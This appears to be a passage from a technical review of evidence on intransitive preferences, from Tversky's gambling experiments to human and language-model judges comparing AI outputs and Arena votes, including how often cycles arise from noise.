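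His other experiment is a little closer to judging text. Thirty-six undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the promising students, 15 this time, and gave them new applicants with scores spaced to suit their earlier choices. They judged each pair three times. Their majority choices formed a cycle in 30.7% of triples, compared with the 19.9% he would have expected from error alone if WST held. One student, when shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake somewhere.

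### How many of the eight were really intransitive?

Researchers have been reanalysing the eight gamblers for four decades, and the answer keeps changing.

| Analysis | What it tested | Students it counts against transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky (1969) | WST | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne (1985) | WST, with a corrected cutoff | 1 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) | Random preference model | 1, plus 1 borderline |
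| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | WST, with Bayes factors | 6 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | Random preference model, with Bayes factors | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues (2024) | WST, with a more accurate cutoff | 3 |

The last three rows come from *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), which also reanalysed four later experiments with the same kind of gambles. The same three students fail both its test of WST and the Bayesian test of the random preference model. Because the two tests agree, three of eight is the most defensible count, although Regenwetter and colleagues would accept only one, and think even that one could be a false alarm.

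### People nobody selected

Regenwetter and colleagues then reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies, using 107 datasets that each pooled many people's choices. Only four datasets significantly violated the random preference model, about as many as we would expect from false alarms. This is weaker evidence for transitivity than it looks, because pooling can hide individual people's cycles.

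Very few studies used unselected participants and had each one repeat the choices enough times. One, by Tsai and Böckenholt, found no significant violations among five people. In another, by Waite, four of 12 gray jays violated the model when choosing food.

So they ran their own experiment. Eighteen Illinois undergraduates, not selected in any way, judged every pair in three sets of five gambles 20 times. The first set was Tversky's, with prizes updated to between $22.40 and $28.00. In the second, all the gambles had the same average value, which should make the choices harder. In the third, the prizes were goods, such as 40 movie rentals or about 15 sandwiches. Only one student significantly violated the random preference model, and did so in both cash sets but not with the goods.

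The researchers point out that two significant results in 54 tests is fewer than chance would give. But both came from one student, with p-values below 0.01, which looks more like an unusual person than like chance. They also ran simulations to check whether the test could have missed violations, and it detected 77% of randomly chosen alternatives to the model.

They also split each student's choices into 20 passes through the ten pairs and counted the circular triples in each pass, which gives a benchmark for data with only one choice per pair. Averaged over the 18 students, about 11% of triples were circular in each of the cash sets and just under 3% with the goods, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Most of these cycles came from students whose choice probabilities were consistent with transitive preferences.

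Ranyard and colleagues interpreted the same kind of data differently. They fitted a model in which the log-odds of choosing the larger prize change linearly with the number of steps between two gambles. If the log-odds cross zero, the person switches from the larger prize to the better chance of winning as the number of steps increases, and some of the choices form a cycle. They also fitted a version in which the log-odds jump suddenly, and compared both versions with transitive models.

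An intransitive version had the most support for 4 of the 18 Illinois students. In two other experiments with unselected participants, the counts were 11 of 29 people in Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's own study and 16 of 30 in a study by Kalenscher and colleagues. The total across all three experiments is 31 of 77, or 40%. A more traditional comparison of model fit gives 24 of 77, or 31%.

Yet an earlier test of WST had found no significant violation among the same 18 students. The results differ partly because a fitted line combines the evidence from all ten pairs, which helps when each pair is repeated only 20 times. But the classification then depends on the best-fitting line, so someone whose line barely crosses zero counts as intransitive, just like someone with a large reversal.

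The best evidence that these counts reflect more than random error is that the violations were predictable. In four of the five experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used each person's other choices, from a pretest or a related set of gambles, to predict who would violate WST. An intransitive model fitted best for 19 of the 29 people they expected to violate it and for only 4 of the other 31.

### Lotteries built to produce cycles

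By the 2010s, researchers generally agreed that real cycles are rare. Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt had suggested in 2008 that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thought intransitive models described more than 5% of people. Butler and Pogrebna took this as a challenge in *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018).

They designed 11 sets of three lotteries, ten meant to produce cycles and one as a control. Each lottery had three equally likely outcomes. Set 4 produced the most cycles:

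| Lottery | Three equally likely outcomes | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

A hundred Warwick undergraduates judged every pair twice, with other tasks in between, and each later played one randomly drawn choice for real money. In set 4, 59% made circular choices in the first round and 60% in the second. All 59 first-round cycles went the same way: students chose the safe £10 over X, X over the long shot Z, and Z over the safe £10.

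Both rates are above the 50% limit for people who satisfy WST and choose independently each time, and far above the one-third limit for people whose preferences are transitive but vary from one choice to the next. So set 4 is very hard to explain without some real intransitivity.

Cycles were less common in the other sets. The average rate over the ten designed sets was 26.5%, close to what coin flips would produce, and the rate in the control set was 6%. But the students' choices weren't random. They made the same choice the second time in 68% of cases, and in 366 of 1,000 opportunities they repeated all three choices in a set. Of those repeated patterns, 117 were cycles. Agreement of 68% implies an error rate of about 20%, and students with a fixed ranking and that error rate on every pair would repeat a cycle in only about 17 of 1,000 opportunities.

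The 51 students who changed their minds least often also produced more cycles than the other 49, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20 compared with 4.6. If cycles were mostly slips, we would expect these students to have produced fewer.

Some pairs could have had much higher error rates than others, which would produce more repeated cycles. Birnbaum, who had been a sceptic, reanalysed the data with his true-and-error model, which allows error rates to differ between pairs. He estimated that 29% of the preference patterns were intransitive, and the evidence was significant in 4 of the 11 sets.

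He then repeated the experiment with 22 people, who judged each pair 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences changed during the study, so even people with truly intransitive preferences may not have had them throughout.

Butler and Pogrebna based the lotteries on the idea that people might choose whichever lottery is more likely to pay the higher amount. In set 4, that would mean choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. But most of the cycles they found, in set 4 and overall, went in the opposite direction.

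The rate of cycles was also very sensitive to the details. Set 8 was set 4 with the lowest prizes of X and Z swapped and the top prize raised from £27 to £30. Those changes cut the cycles from 119 out of 200 to 42.

### What do the figures of 19% and 14% refer to?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their response-time test to two datasets from earlier experiments. In the larger one, collected by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people judged 20 pairs of gambles 12 times in each of four conditions. In the smaller one, collected by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people judged ten pairs 20 times each in a brain scanner, with four seconds per choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that 19% of cycles in the larger dataset and 14% in the smaller involve genuinely nontransitive preferences.

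These are percentages of loops of options, not of people. The paper uses "cycle of alternatives" for any such loop, such as A to B to C and back to A, whether or not anyone's preferences go round it. The method could identify a person's preference for every pair in, on average, 21% of loops in the larger dataset and 54% in the smaller. Preferences went in a circle in 19% and 14% of those loops, respectively. The cycles that the method identified therefore make up only about 4% and 7% of all loops.

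Nobody knows how many of the remaining loops are real cycles. The researchers see little reason to expect a different rate there, since people violated WST in 21% and 15% of all loops, close to the 19% and 14%, but they call this evidence only suggestive. They also had to estimate response-time distributions from 12 or 20 choices per pair, so some of the cycles they identified may be due to sampling error.

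People choose more slowly when they are torn, so if cycles came mostly from noise, they should usually include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used this simpler check in a later version of their paper (2024). In the larger dataset, 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity (WST) involved only pairs that the person judged faster than usual. In the smaller dataset, 90% did.

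People varied widely. In the smaller dataset, the share of each participant's identified loops that were circular ranged from zero to 50%, and half of the participants were at 9% or below.

### Strong stochastic transitivity fails more often

So far the violations have been of WST or the random preference model. Bradley-Terry-style scores also require strong stochastic transitivity (SST), which is much easier to violate. In Birnbaum's example, someone is torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and picks each half the time. If we add a dollar to the Rome trip, she will always take it over the plain Rome trip, but she will still pick it over Paris only half the time. SST requires her to pick it over Paris every time. Her choices do satisfy both WST and moderate stochastic transitivity (MST).

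Similarity between options led to violations of SST in classic experiments by Becker and colleagues (1963), Tversky and Russo (1969), and Mellers and Biagini (1994). More recent violation rates are hard to find because, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note, the literature has concentrated on WST. But Tversky published the choice shares of all eight students in his gambling experiment, so we can count the SST violations among their 80 triples (ten per student).

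| Condition | Triples that break it | Share of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| WST | 27 | 34% |
| MST | 54 | 68% |
| SST | 66 | 83% |

Exact ties account for five of the WST failures and four of the SST failures. Even the most consistent student, who never broke WST or MST, broke SST in three of ten triples.

Some of this is random error. The Bradley-Terry rater from earlier sections, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.778, satisfies SST. But if she judged each pair 20 times, her observed shares would break it 30% to 40% of the time, depending on how we treat ties. They would break MST only about 5% of the time, so error can't explain most of the 54 failures. The bigger problem is that Tversky selected these students for a pattern that breaks all three conditions, so the shares of violations in the table are surely too high for people in general. The gap between WST and SST is more informative than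 either figure.

People's choices can also satisfy SST without fitting Bradley-Terry. Ranyard and colleagues had data on 90 people across their five experiments. For 26 of them, the best-supported model gave the same chance of taking the larger prize for every pair, however far apart the gambles were. SST allows someone to take the larger prize 80% of the time in every pair. But under Bradley-Terry, if three gambles are ordered by prize and the chance is 80% for each neighbouring pair, it must be 94% for the first and last. Bradley-Terry could fit a constant share only if that share were 50% or close to 100%.

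### How much do gambles resemble long texts?

A gamble in these experiments consists of two or three numbers, while a chatbot's answer may be several hundred words long. The differences between the two matter in at least four ways, some of which could make people's comparisons of chatbot answers more transitive than their choices between gambles, and some less.

Most of these participants played for money. People who vote on a public leaderboard win nothing by choosing well, so we might expect them to make more careless errors. But money doesn't prevent cycles, since Butler and Pogrebna's students produced them while playing for up to £30. Cycles also appeared in choices between imaginary college applicants, where nothing was at stake.

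Tversky's students couldn't say for sure whether any pair had come up twice, although each came up four times per session. But raters are more likely to remember long answers. They also couldn't read two long answers as fast as people made choices in the larger response-time dataset. Its 60 participants each made 960 choices in four sessions of about 45 minutes, or about one every 11 seconds.

**Number of attributes.** Tversky's gambles differed in two ways and his applicants in three, and he showed participants these differences explicitly. AI answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone, layout and many other ways, and raters have to notice the differences themselves. More attributes may well mean more cycles. When Tversky piloted the applicant task with two scores per applicant, considerably fewer students showed the intransitive pattern, but he also ran those sessions in groups, so the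 number of scores may not be the reason.

Tversky argued that people are more likely to compare options one attribute at a time, which can make their preferences cyclic, when the display puts the attributes next to each other. When they see one whole option and then the next, they are more likely to form an overall impression of each. Reading two long answers is closer to the second case. He didn't test this, but if he was right, long answers should produce fewer of these cycles than gambles do.

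The most important difference between these experiments and comparisons of AI outputs is probably how the options were chosen. Tversky arranged his gambles so that every gain in one respect came with a loss in the other, and Butler and Pogrebna searched for lotteries likely to produce intransitive choices. Nobody designs chatbot answers that way. Often one answer is better in every respect the rater cares about, so the rater has no trade-off to make.

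The evidence on choices between ordinary goods, rather than gambles, is mixed. The Illinois students had very few cycles when the prizes were things like sandwiches and movie rentals. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite several studies in which people frequently violated transitivity when choosing between sound systems, flights or software packages, all of which have several attributes to weigh. They describe the evidence for hypothetical medical treatments as less robust. A rater comparing three close answers, each better than the others in some way, is probably in a similar position to someone choosing a flight.

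## How often do single raters contradict themselves about AI outputs?

Nobody appears to have published a direct answer. Tests of weak or strong stochastic transitivity (WST or SST) need many repeated choices from one person, and no study seems to have collected enough from people judging language-model responses. The existing evidence is indirect. In a small retest, people who judged the same two responses again three days later picked the same one only 68% of the time. That much inconsistency could produce a cycle in about one of every six sets of three responses, even if nobody's preferences are circular.

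Some papers treat cycles in human preferences as an established fact. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference learning, says that human preferences exhibit cycles, but the work it cites for this claim presents a method for training models on such preferences and does not measure them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also treats human intransitivity as established, though it notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

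### Which datasets could answer the question?

A direct test requires one rater to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, and to repeat each comparison. Otherwise, a cycle could come from differences between people or prompts, or from a one-off mistake.

Many well-known datasets can't contain a cycle. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs. The pairs from each ranking are therefore transitive, even if the labeler would have contradicted themselves when shown each pair separately.

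Scores have the same effect. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations with chatbots, participants score each response on a slider. SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries, has scores from 1 to 5, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses these scores as its human standard. The transitivity violations that paper reports come from language models that compared some of the same summaries in pairs. Repeated scores can still show how noisy a person's judgments are, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses annotators' inconsistency to diagnose whether their recorded preferences are valid.

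Other datasets have real pairwise choices but only one pair per prompt. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgments on more than 40,000 such pairs from over 6,400 annotators, with three to five people judging each pair. They kept the three judgments that agreed most for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. This probably improves the data for training, but it also removes much of the inconsistency we would want to study.

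Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Artificial Hivemind*. For their Infinity-Chat dataset, they had 25 people judge each of ten pairs of responses for each of 50 prompts. One person's cycle could show up only if that person compared all three pairs in some triple of responses, which depends on how the researchers picked the pairs. If they drew the ten pairs at random from 15 responses, the number they used for a separate set of ratings, we would expect only about 15 triples with all three pairs included across all 50 prompts.

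For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI had the same labeler compare several pairs of summaries for each passage, up to all three pairs among three summaries, because reading a long passage took most of the labeler's time. The complete triples could be used to calculate a cycle rate for single-shot data. The labelers had unusually clear instructions to judge coverage, accuracy and coherence, and to judge each summary against what a summary of that length could achieve, so that longer ones wouldn't win automatically.

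The table shows how these datasets compare, along with several others discussed below.

| Data | Separate choices between pairs? | Does one rater judge all three pairs in a triple? | Does the same rater repeat pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No, rankings | Cycles impossible | Cycles impossible |
| PRISM | No, slider scores | Cycles impossible | Cycles impossible |
| SummEval | No, scores from 1 to 5 | Cycles impossible | Cycles impossible |
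| HelpSteer3-Preference | Yes | No, one pair per prompt | No |
| Infinity-Chat | Yes | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI's book summaries | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| LFQA-HP-1M | Mostly inferred from forum scores | Not in its two largest sources | No |
| Student judgments in SAGE | Yes | Not by design | No, a different student judges the second time |
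| Retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) | Yes | No, one pair per query | Yes, after three days |

None of them meets every condition. Only one of them repeats pairs with the same rater, and it has no triples. Another is the only one that clearly has triples from one rater, but it doesn't repeat any pairs.

### Two large collections of comparisons

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) looks promising because of its size. It contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. This averages more than four comparisons per question, so many questions should have three or more answers.

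But most of the raw material comes from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments that nobody compared side by side. Comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher score. This rule can't produce a cycle, because if A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A is also later and higher-scoring than C. The scores also combine many readers' votes, and people, not AI, wrote most of the comments.

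The two smaller sources are Chatbot Arena, with 33,000 conversations in which visitors voted between two chatbots, and LFQA Eval, with about 17,000 long-form questions. Each arena visitor votes on only one pair of responses, so their votes don't form a triple.

Jahan and colleagues report how often preferences form a cycle, but only for three language models acting as judges. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The paper includes no human rate, and the SHP-2 part of the data couldn't be used to calculate one.

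OpenAI's earlier work on summaries is more useful. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid and trained labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The public release has 64,832 comparisons, according to *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark of semantic understanding. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but OpenAI drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to check how often labelers agreed with one another. They agreed 72% of the time.

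That 72% measures agreement between people, but it is also a rough lower bound on how often an average OpenAI labeler would have repeated her own choice. Two labelers can disagree because their tastes differ or because one of them made a mistake, while a labeler disagrees with herself only if she made a mistake or changed her mind. If choices are independent, labelers will therefore agree with themselves at least as often, on average, as they agree with each other.

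Raters' consistency depends a great deal on what they are comparing. OpenAI's researchers also judged summaries, and they agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model and were hard to tell apart, and about 80% of the time when one came from a model and the other from a person. Agreement rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. The increase suggests that much of the inconsistency in ordinary labeling comes from missed details and different readings of the task, though discussion may also have pushed people to conform.

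### Students comparing six answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most complete set of comparisons in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They built SAGE, a test suite for language models that judge other models' answers, and gave a sample of it to people as a baseline. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs. Every pair is judged twice, once in each order, for a total of 30 judgments per question. The judge can pick either answer or call them equal.

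There is an easy set and a hard set. For the easy set, six models of very different ability each wrote one answer, which is roughly what happens on a leaderboard. For the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are much more alike. This is closer to training, where developers often compare several answers from the same model.

Feng and colleagues report two measures. Pair instability is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two judgments don't match. For example, a judge might pick A when A comes first and B when B comes first. The number of order violations is the smallest number of the 30 judgments that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

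Twenty graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions. On the easy set, pair instability was 0.145 and order violations averaged 2.239 per question, compared with 0.332 and 6.523 on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that human judgment is noisy and not strictly transitive.

These figures don't show that any student contradicted herself. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could remember her earlier answer. If one student always prefers the shorter answer and another always prefers the longer one, a pair they share will count as unstable even though both students are consistent. Feng and colleagues say that the design captures the stability of "human consensus", which is a property of the group.

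Order violations also contain less information about transitivity than they seem to. No ranking can place A above B in one presentation and below it in the other, so if the two judgments of a pair don't match, at least one has to change to fit a ranking, regardless of the other pairs. The number of order violations is therefore at least the number of unstable pairs, which is 15 times the pair instability. Only violations beyond that number can come from conflicts between different pairs, such as cycles.

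| Judge and set | Pair instability | Order violations | Minimum from unstable pairs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, easy | 0.145 | 2.239 | 2.18 | 0.06 |
| Students, hard | 0.332 | 6.523 | 4.98 | 1.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 0.072 | 1.091 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 0.250 | 4.079 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-235B, hard | 0.331 | 5.183 | 4.97 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard | 0.573 | 8.869 | 8.60 | 0.27 |

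After we subtract the unstable pairs, almost no violations remain on the easy set, and about 1.5 per question remain on the hard set. Overruling a stable pair means changing both of its judgments, so 1.5 violations correspond to at most 0.75 stable pairs per question, out of about ten.

Random error could account for most of this. If the students shared one ranking of the six answers and each judgment went against it with the same probability e, the two judgments of a pair would fail to match with probability 2e(1 − e). An instability of 0.332 implies that e is about 21%, or 6.3 of the 30 judgments. Changing those judgments would restore the shared ranking, so we would expect at most 6.3 order violations per question. The students had 6.5. This calculation ignores ties and assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. If some were harder than others, the limit would be higher, so the students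 could have produced these results without anyone having circular preferences.

Qwen3-235B's pair instability on the hard set was almost identical to the students', but its remainder was only a seventh as large. This is probably because each model judged everything alone, while the students were twenty people with different tastes. A model that favors whichever answer comes first will contradict itself on close pairs, but this doesn't create conflicts among the pairs on which it is stable. Twenty people can produce such conflicts by disagreeing with each other. The comparison is only approximate, since the models judged all 650 questions and the students judged a sample.

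The model results do describe single judges. Feng and colleagues tested 13 models released by 2025. Even the most consistent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave mismatched judgments on a quarter of the hard pairs. When a model first wrote down criteria for a question and then used them for every pair, pair instability fell by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%. This suggests that some of the models' inconsistency came from applying different standards to different pairs. Having several models vote usually improved consistency a little, but having them debate usually reduced it.

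Nobody tested whether written criteria would help the students too. The time each comparison takes may explain why direct tests of individual raters are missing. Feng and colleagues found that a single comparison took 7.3 minutes on average in the easy set and 10.4 minutes in the hard one. If a rater prefers the same answer in a pair 60% of the time, a test of WST would require comparing each of three pairs 240 times. That would take one person about 125 hours at the slower pace, and even 50 repeats of each pair would take 26 hours.

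### The same pair three days later

Asking the same person twice about one pair takes much less work, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small retest of this kind. The study tests whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it knows about them. Participants supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. For each question, they read two new answers from the same model, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. They rated one answer as much better or slightly better, or called the two about the same.

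Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

When people had called an answer slightly better, they picked it again not much more than half the time. Even when they had called it much better, they did not pick it again in about a quarter of cases. The researchers therefore trained and tested their model only on the "much better" judgments.

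The retest is too small to support precise claims. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 78% for overall agreement, but the interval should be wider because only ten people took part. The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible but not statistically significant, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

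The 68% figure also isn't quite a repeat rate for forced choices, because returning participants could say the answers were about the same, which did not count as agreement. In the full dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If 18% of the repeat judgments were also ties, and half of those participants would have repeated their first choice when forced to choose, agreement would have been about 77%.

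The pairs were also unusual because a language model had screened 100 questions from each participant and kept the 15 where personal details made the biggest difference to the answer. The answers in each pair were therefore visibly different, and people might be even less consistent when answers are nearly the same. On the other hand, some participants may reasonably have changed their minds within three days about how much a chatbot should use their personal details, which would count as inconsistency in the retest.

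### How many cycles would this much noise produce?

Each participant saw only one pair of answers per question, so the retest couldn't reveal a cycle. But we can work out how many cycles to expect from the same amount of noise if raters have transitive preferences.

Suppose a rater has a fixed order of preference and picks the answer she prefers with the same probability p in all three pairs. If her choices are independent, she reverses her choice on a repeated pair with probability 2p(1 − p), so 68% agreement means that p is 0.8. Her chance of producing a cycle is p(1 − p), or 16%, even though her choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST). In this model, the expected cycle rate is half the reversal rate at any level of agreement.

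| Who agreed | Agreement | Expected cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, first judgment "slightly better" | 58.6% | 21% |
| Same person, all judgments | 68.0% | 16% |
| Same person, first judgment "much better" | 73.9% | 13% |
| Different OpenAI labelers | 72% | At most 14% for an average labeler |

The last row is a maximum because labelers should agree with themselves at least as often as with each other. The uncertainty in the retest also makes the cycle rate uncertain, since 57% agreement corresponds to a cycle rate of 22%, and 78% agreement to 11%. With the adjustment for ties, the estimate would be a little under 12%.

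The assumption that all pairs are equally hard matters just as much. If three answers are evenly spaced on a Bradley-Terry scale, A against C is an easier choice than A against B or B against C, and average agreement of 68% implies a cycle rate of about 12%. But if a rater always picks A over C and is equally likely to pick either answer in the other two pairs, her average agreement is 67% and her choices form a cycle 25% of the time.

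This makes 16% a rough benchmark for single-shot data, not an estimate of how often people's preferences are circular. If OpenAI's labelers had produced cycles in 15% of their triples of book summaries, that wouldn't show that their preferences were intransitive, but a rate of 40% would be much harder to explain as noise. A rate of 2% would suggest that the labelers were far more consistent than the people in the retest, or that the summaries differed more clearly in quality.

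Agreement between a person's repeated choices can't rule out real cycles, because someone with a firm circular preference would produce the same cycle every time. Butler and Pogrebna's students also repeated 68% of their choices, yet in the lotteries designed to produce cycles, their average cycle rate was well above the 16% benchmark. The researchers could tell that some of these cycles were real only because the students had judged complete triples twice.

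### What about judges of other material?

People also compare machine translations, generated images and synthetic speech in pairs. A cycle rate from any of these comparisons would show how often single raters contradict themselves only if single raters had judged complete triples more than once.

Researchers have also counted cycles for single judges comparing search results, which are long texts, though not AI outputs in the sense used here. In a 2008 study by Carterette and colleagues, cited in Hui and Berberich's *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), six trained judges compared web documents for relevance to a search query. Their choices were transitive in 99% of triples overall, and in at least 98% for every judge. The overall cycle rate of 1% is far below the 16% benchmark. If all pairs were equally hard, a judge who saw the same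 pair twice would make the same choice about 98% of the time.

Hui and Berberich tested whether this holds for crowd workers, who are cheaper but less reliable. They took 12 search queries with 12 documents each and collected three judgments of every pair. Because a worker rarely judged all three pairs in a triple, they took the majority vote on each pair before looking for cycles. On average, 96% of triples were transitive, with a range of 91% to 100% across queries.

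Individual workers could have produced cycles much more often than the 4% rate in the pooled votes, because majority voting removes noise. The reported agreement statistic implies that two workers agreed about 75% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, single votes with that much disagreement would form cycles in about 12.5% of triples. Combining three votes per pair would reduce this to between 5% and 6%, which is close to what Hui and Berberich found.

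The documents also made the task easier than comparing AI answers of similar quality. For each query, Hui and Berberich chose four documents that expert assessors had rated highly relevant, four rated relevant and four rated irrelevant. In 48 of the 66 pairs, the two documents had different grades, and only 12 of the 220 triples had three documents of the same grade. A dataset with six answers from the same chatbot would have far more pairs that are close in quality.

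When their workers could also say that two documents were equally relevant, the share of transitive triples fell to 75%, and most of the failures involved ties. Of the triples with no ties, 98% were transitive, compared with 32% of those with two or more. A worker may see no difference between A and B, and none between B and C, but still notice that A is better than C. This breaks the rule that equality should carry over from one pair to the next, but it isn't a cycle. A study that counts such cases as intransitive will report a much higher rate of intransitivity than one that forces a choice.

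The two rates also need different baselines. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, points out that random forced choices are transitive 75% of the time, while random choices among "better", "worse" and "equal" are transitive only 48% of the time (13 in 27). He suggests that this could explain why Hui and Berberich found that forced choices were transitive but choices with ties were not. It explains only part of the difference, because a gap remains after adjusting for chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect transitivity, the forced choices score 0.84 and the choices with ties score 0.52.

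Amidei also proposes counting transitive triples as a routine check on people who evaluate computer-generated text. This would take less work than having them judge everything again, and the triples could come from the original annotation. His paper has no human data, only an invented example with three annotators. He warns that the check is less suitable when the question is vague, as with "overall quality", because an annotator may think about grammar in one comparison and fluency in the next. Questions about AI responses are often this vague. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, chose the answer they would prefer to receive, while Carterette's judges only had to decide which document was more relevant.

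## What do arena votes show, and what do they hide?

Arena has one of the largest public collections of human votes on AI answers. A visitor writes a prompt, two models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site collected more than two million votes on over 150 models in its first year (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*).

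Each prompt normally gets a single vote. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in the totals, those results come from different prompts and mostly from different people. Nobody compared the same three answers with each other, so we can't trace a cycle between models back to one person. We can still use arena votes to test whether the pooled results fit a single score per model, and there are enough votes to detect small departures from that fit.

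### What voter identifiers could show

Some of Arena's public releases include an identifier for each voter. One covers 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, with votes from about 13,000 IP addresses, or roughly 2.5 votes per address. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept only the voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people who cast an average of 103 votes each on 20 models.

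Twenty models make 190 pairs, so even these frequent voters judged most pairs once or not at all. If the pairs came up at random and a third of the votes were ties, each voter would have picked a winner in all three pairs for about 32 of the 1,140 possible triples of models. The 42 voters together would have about 1,300 such triples, enough to calculate a cycle rate. An average rate clearly above 25% would be evidence that individual voters violate strong stochastic transitivity (SST) when they judge models across prompts. But each vote would still be on a different prompt, so a cycle could just mean that the voter likes one model for code and another for letters.

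Liu and colleagues used the identifiers for something else. Their model gives each voter a number θ for how sharply she distinguishes between models:

log-odds that the voter picks A over B = θ × [ s(A) − s(B) ]

A voter with a large θ nearly always picks the AI model with the higher score, and a voter with θ near zero picks almost at random. The scores s are the same for everyone. This statistical model predicted held-out votes slightly better than one with the same θ for every voter, at 0.758 versus 0.750 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

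But this model can't represent a personal cycle. A voter's choices follow the shared ranking or its exact reverse, whatever her θ, so every voter satisfies SST by construction. Someone who consistently prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones will get a low or negative θ, as if she were careless. Liu and colleagues suggest warning or removing voters with negative θ, which could remove people with unusual tastes along with people who click at random.

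The much larger log of 1.8 million votes discussed below also identifies voters. It probably includes many more people who voted often, and counting their cycles would add useful evidence, even though the log doesn't include the text of the prompts.

### Does one score per model fit the votes?

Arena votes are not exactly transitive. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested this on 57,477 votes. Xing dropped ties, then model pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

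Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons, so they must sum to zero round any loop. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a leftover part that does not sum to zero round loops. The leftover made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. Random variation alone creates some leftover, so he simulated 2,000 datasets in which Bradley-Terry was true. Their leftover averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them had as much as the real votes (p = 0.008).

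The misfit is tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for random variation. For comparison, the result of a coin flip carries one bit. No single triple of models stood out. The evidence of misfit also weakens when each tie counts as half a win for each side, with p rising to 0.06 on the same pairs.

Such a misfit can arise without a cycle, as Singh and Davidov pointed out, and even when everyone agrees which model is better. Suppose all voters agree that A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, but some voters are four times as discerning as others. If the discerning voters (θ = 2) judge A against B, A wins 73% of those votes. If the others (θ = 0.5) judge the remaining pairs, B beats C 56% of the time and A beats C only 62% of the time. The pooled votes violate SST even though every voter fits Bradley-Terry and has the same ranking.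 Differences this large are realistic, at least for simple visual judgments. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and the most discerning person's θ was six times the least discerning person's.

Xing's own explanation is limited attention. Voters may miss an important difference if it is hard to spot, which makes the votes on that pair closer to even than they should be. He notes that the Arena result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

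### Votes between related models

A more specific pattern appears when we separate related models from unrelated ones. Labs often release several versions of a model, or the same generation in several sizes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether votes between such related models fit Bradley-Terry. They expected a poor fit because classic experiments had found that people distinguish similar options more sharply than scores predict.

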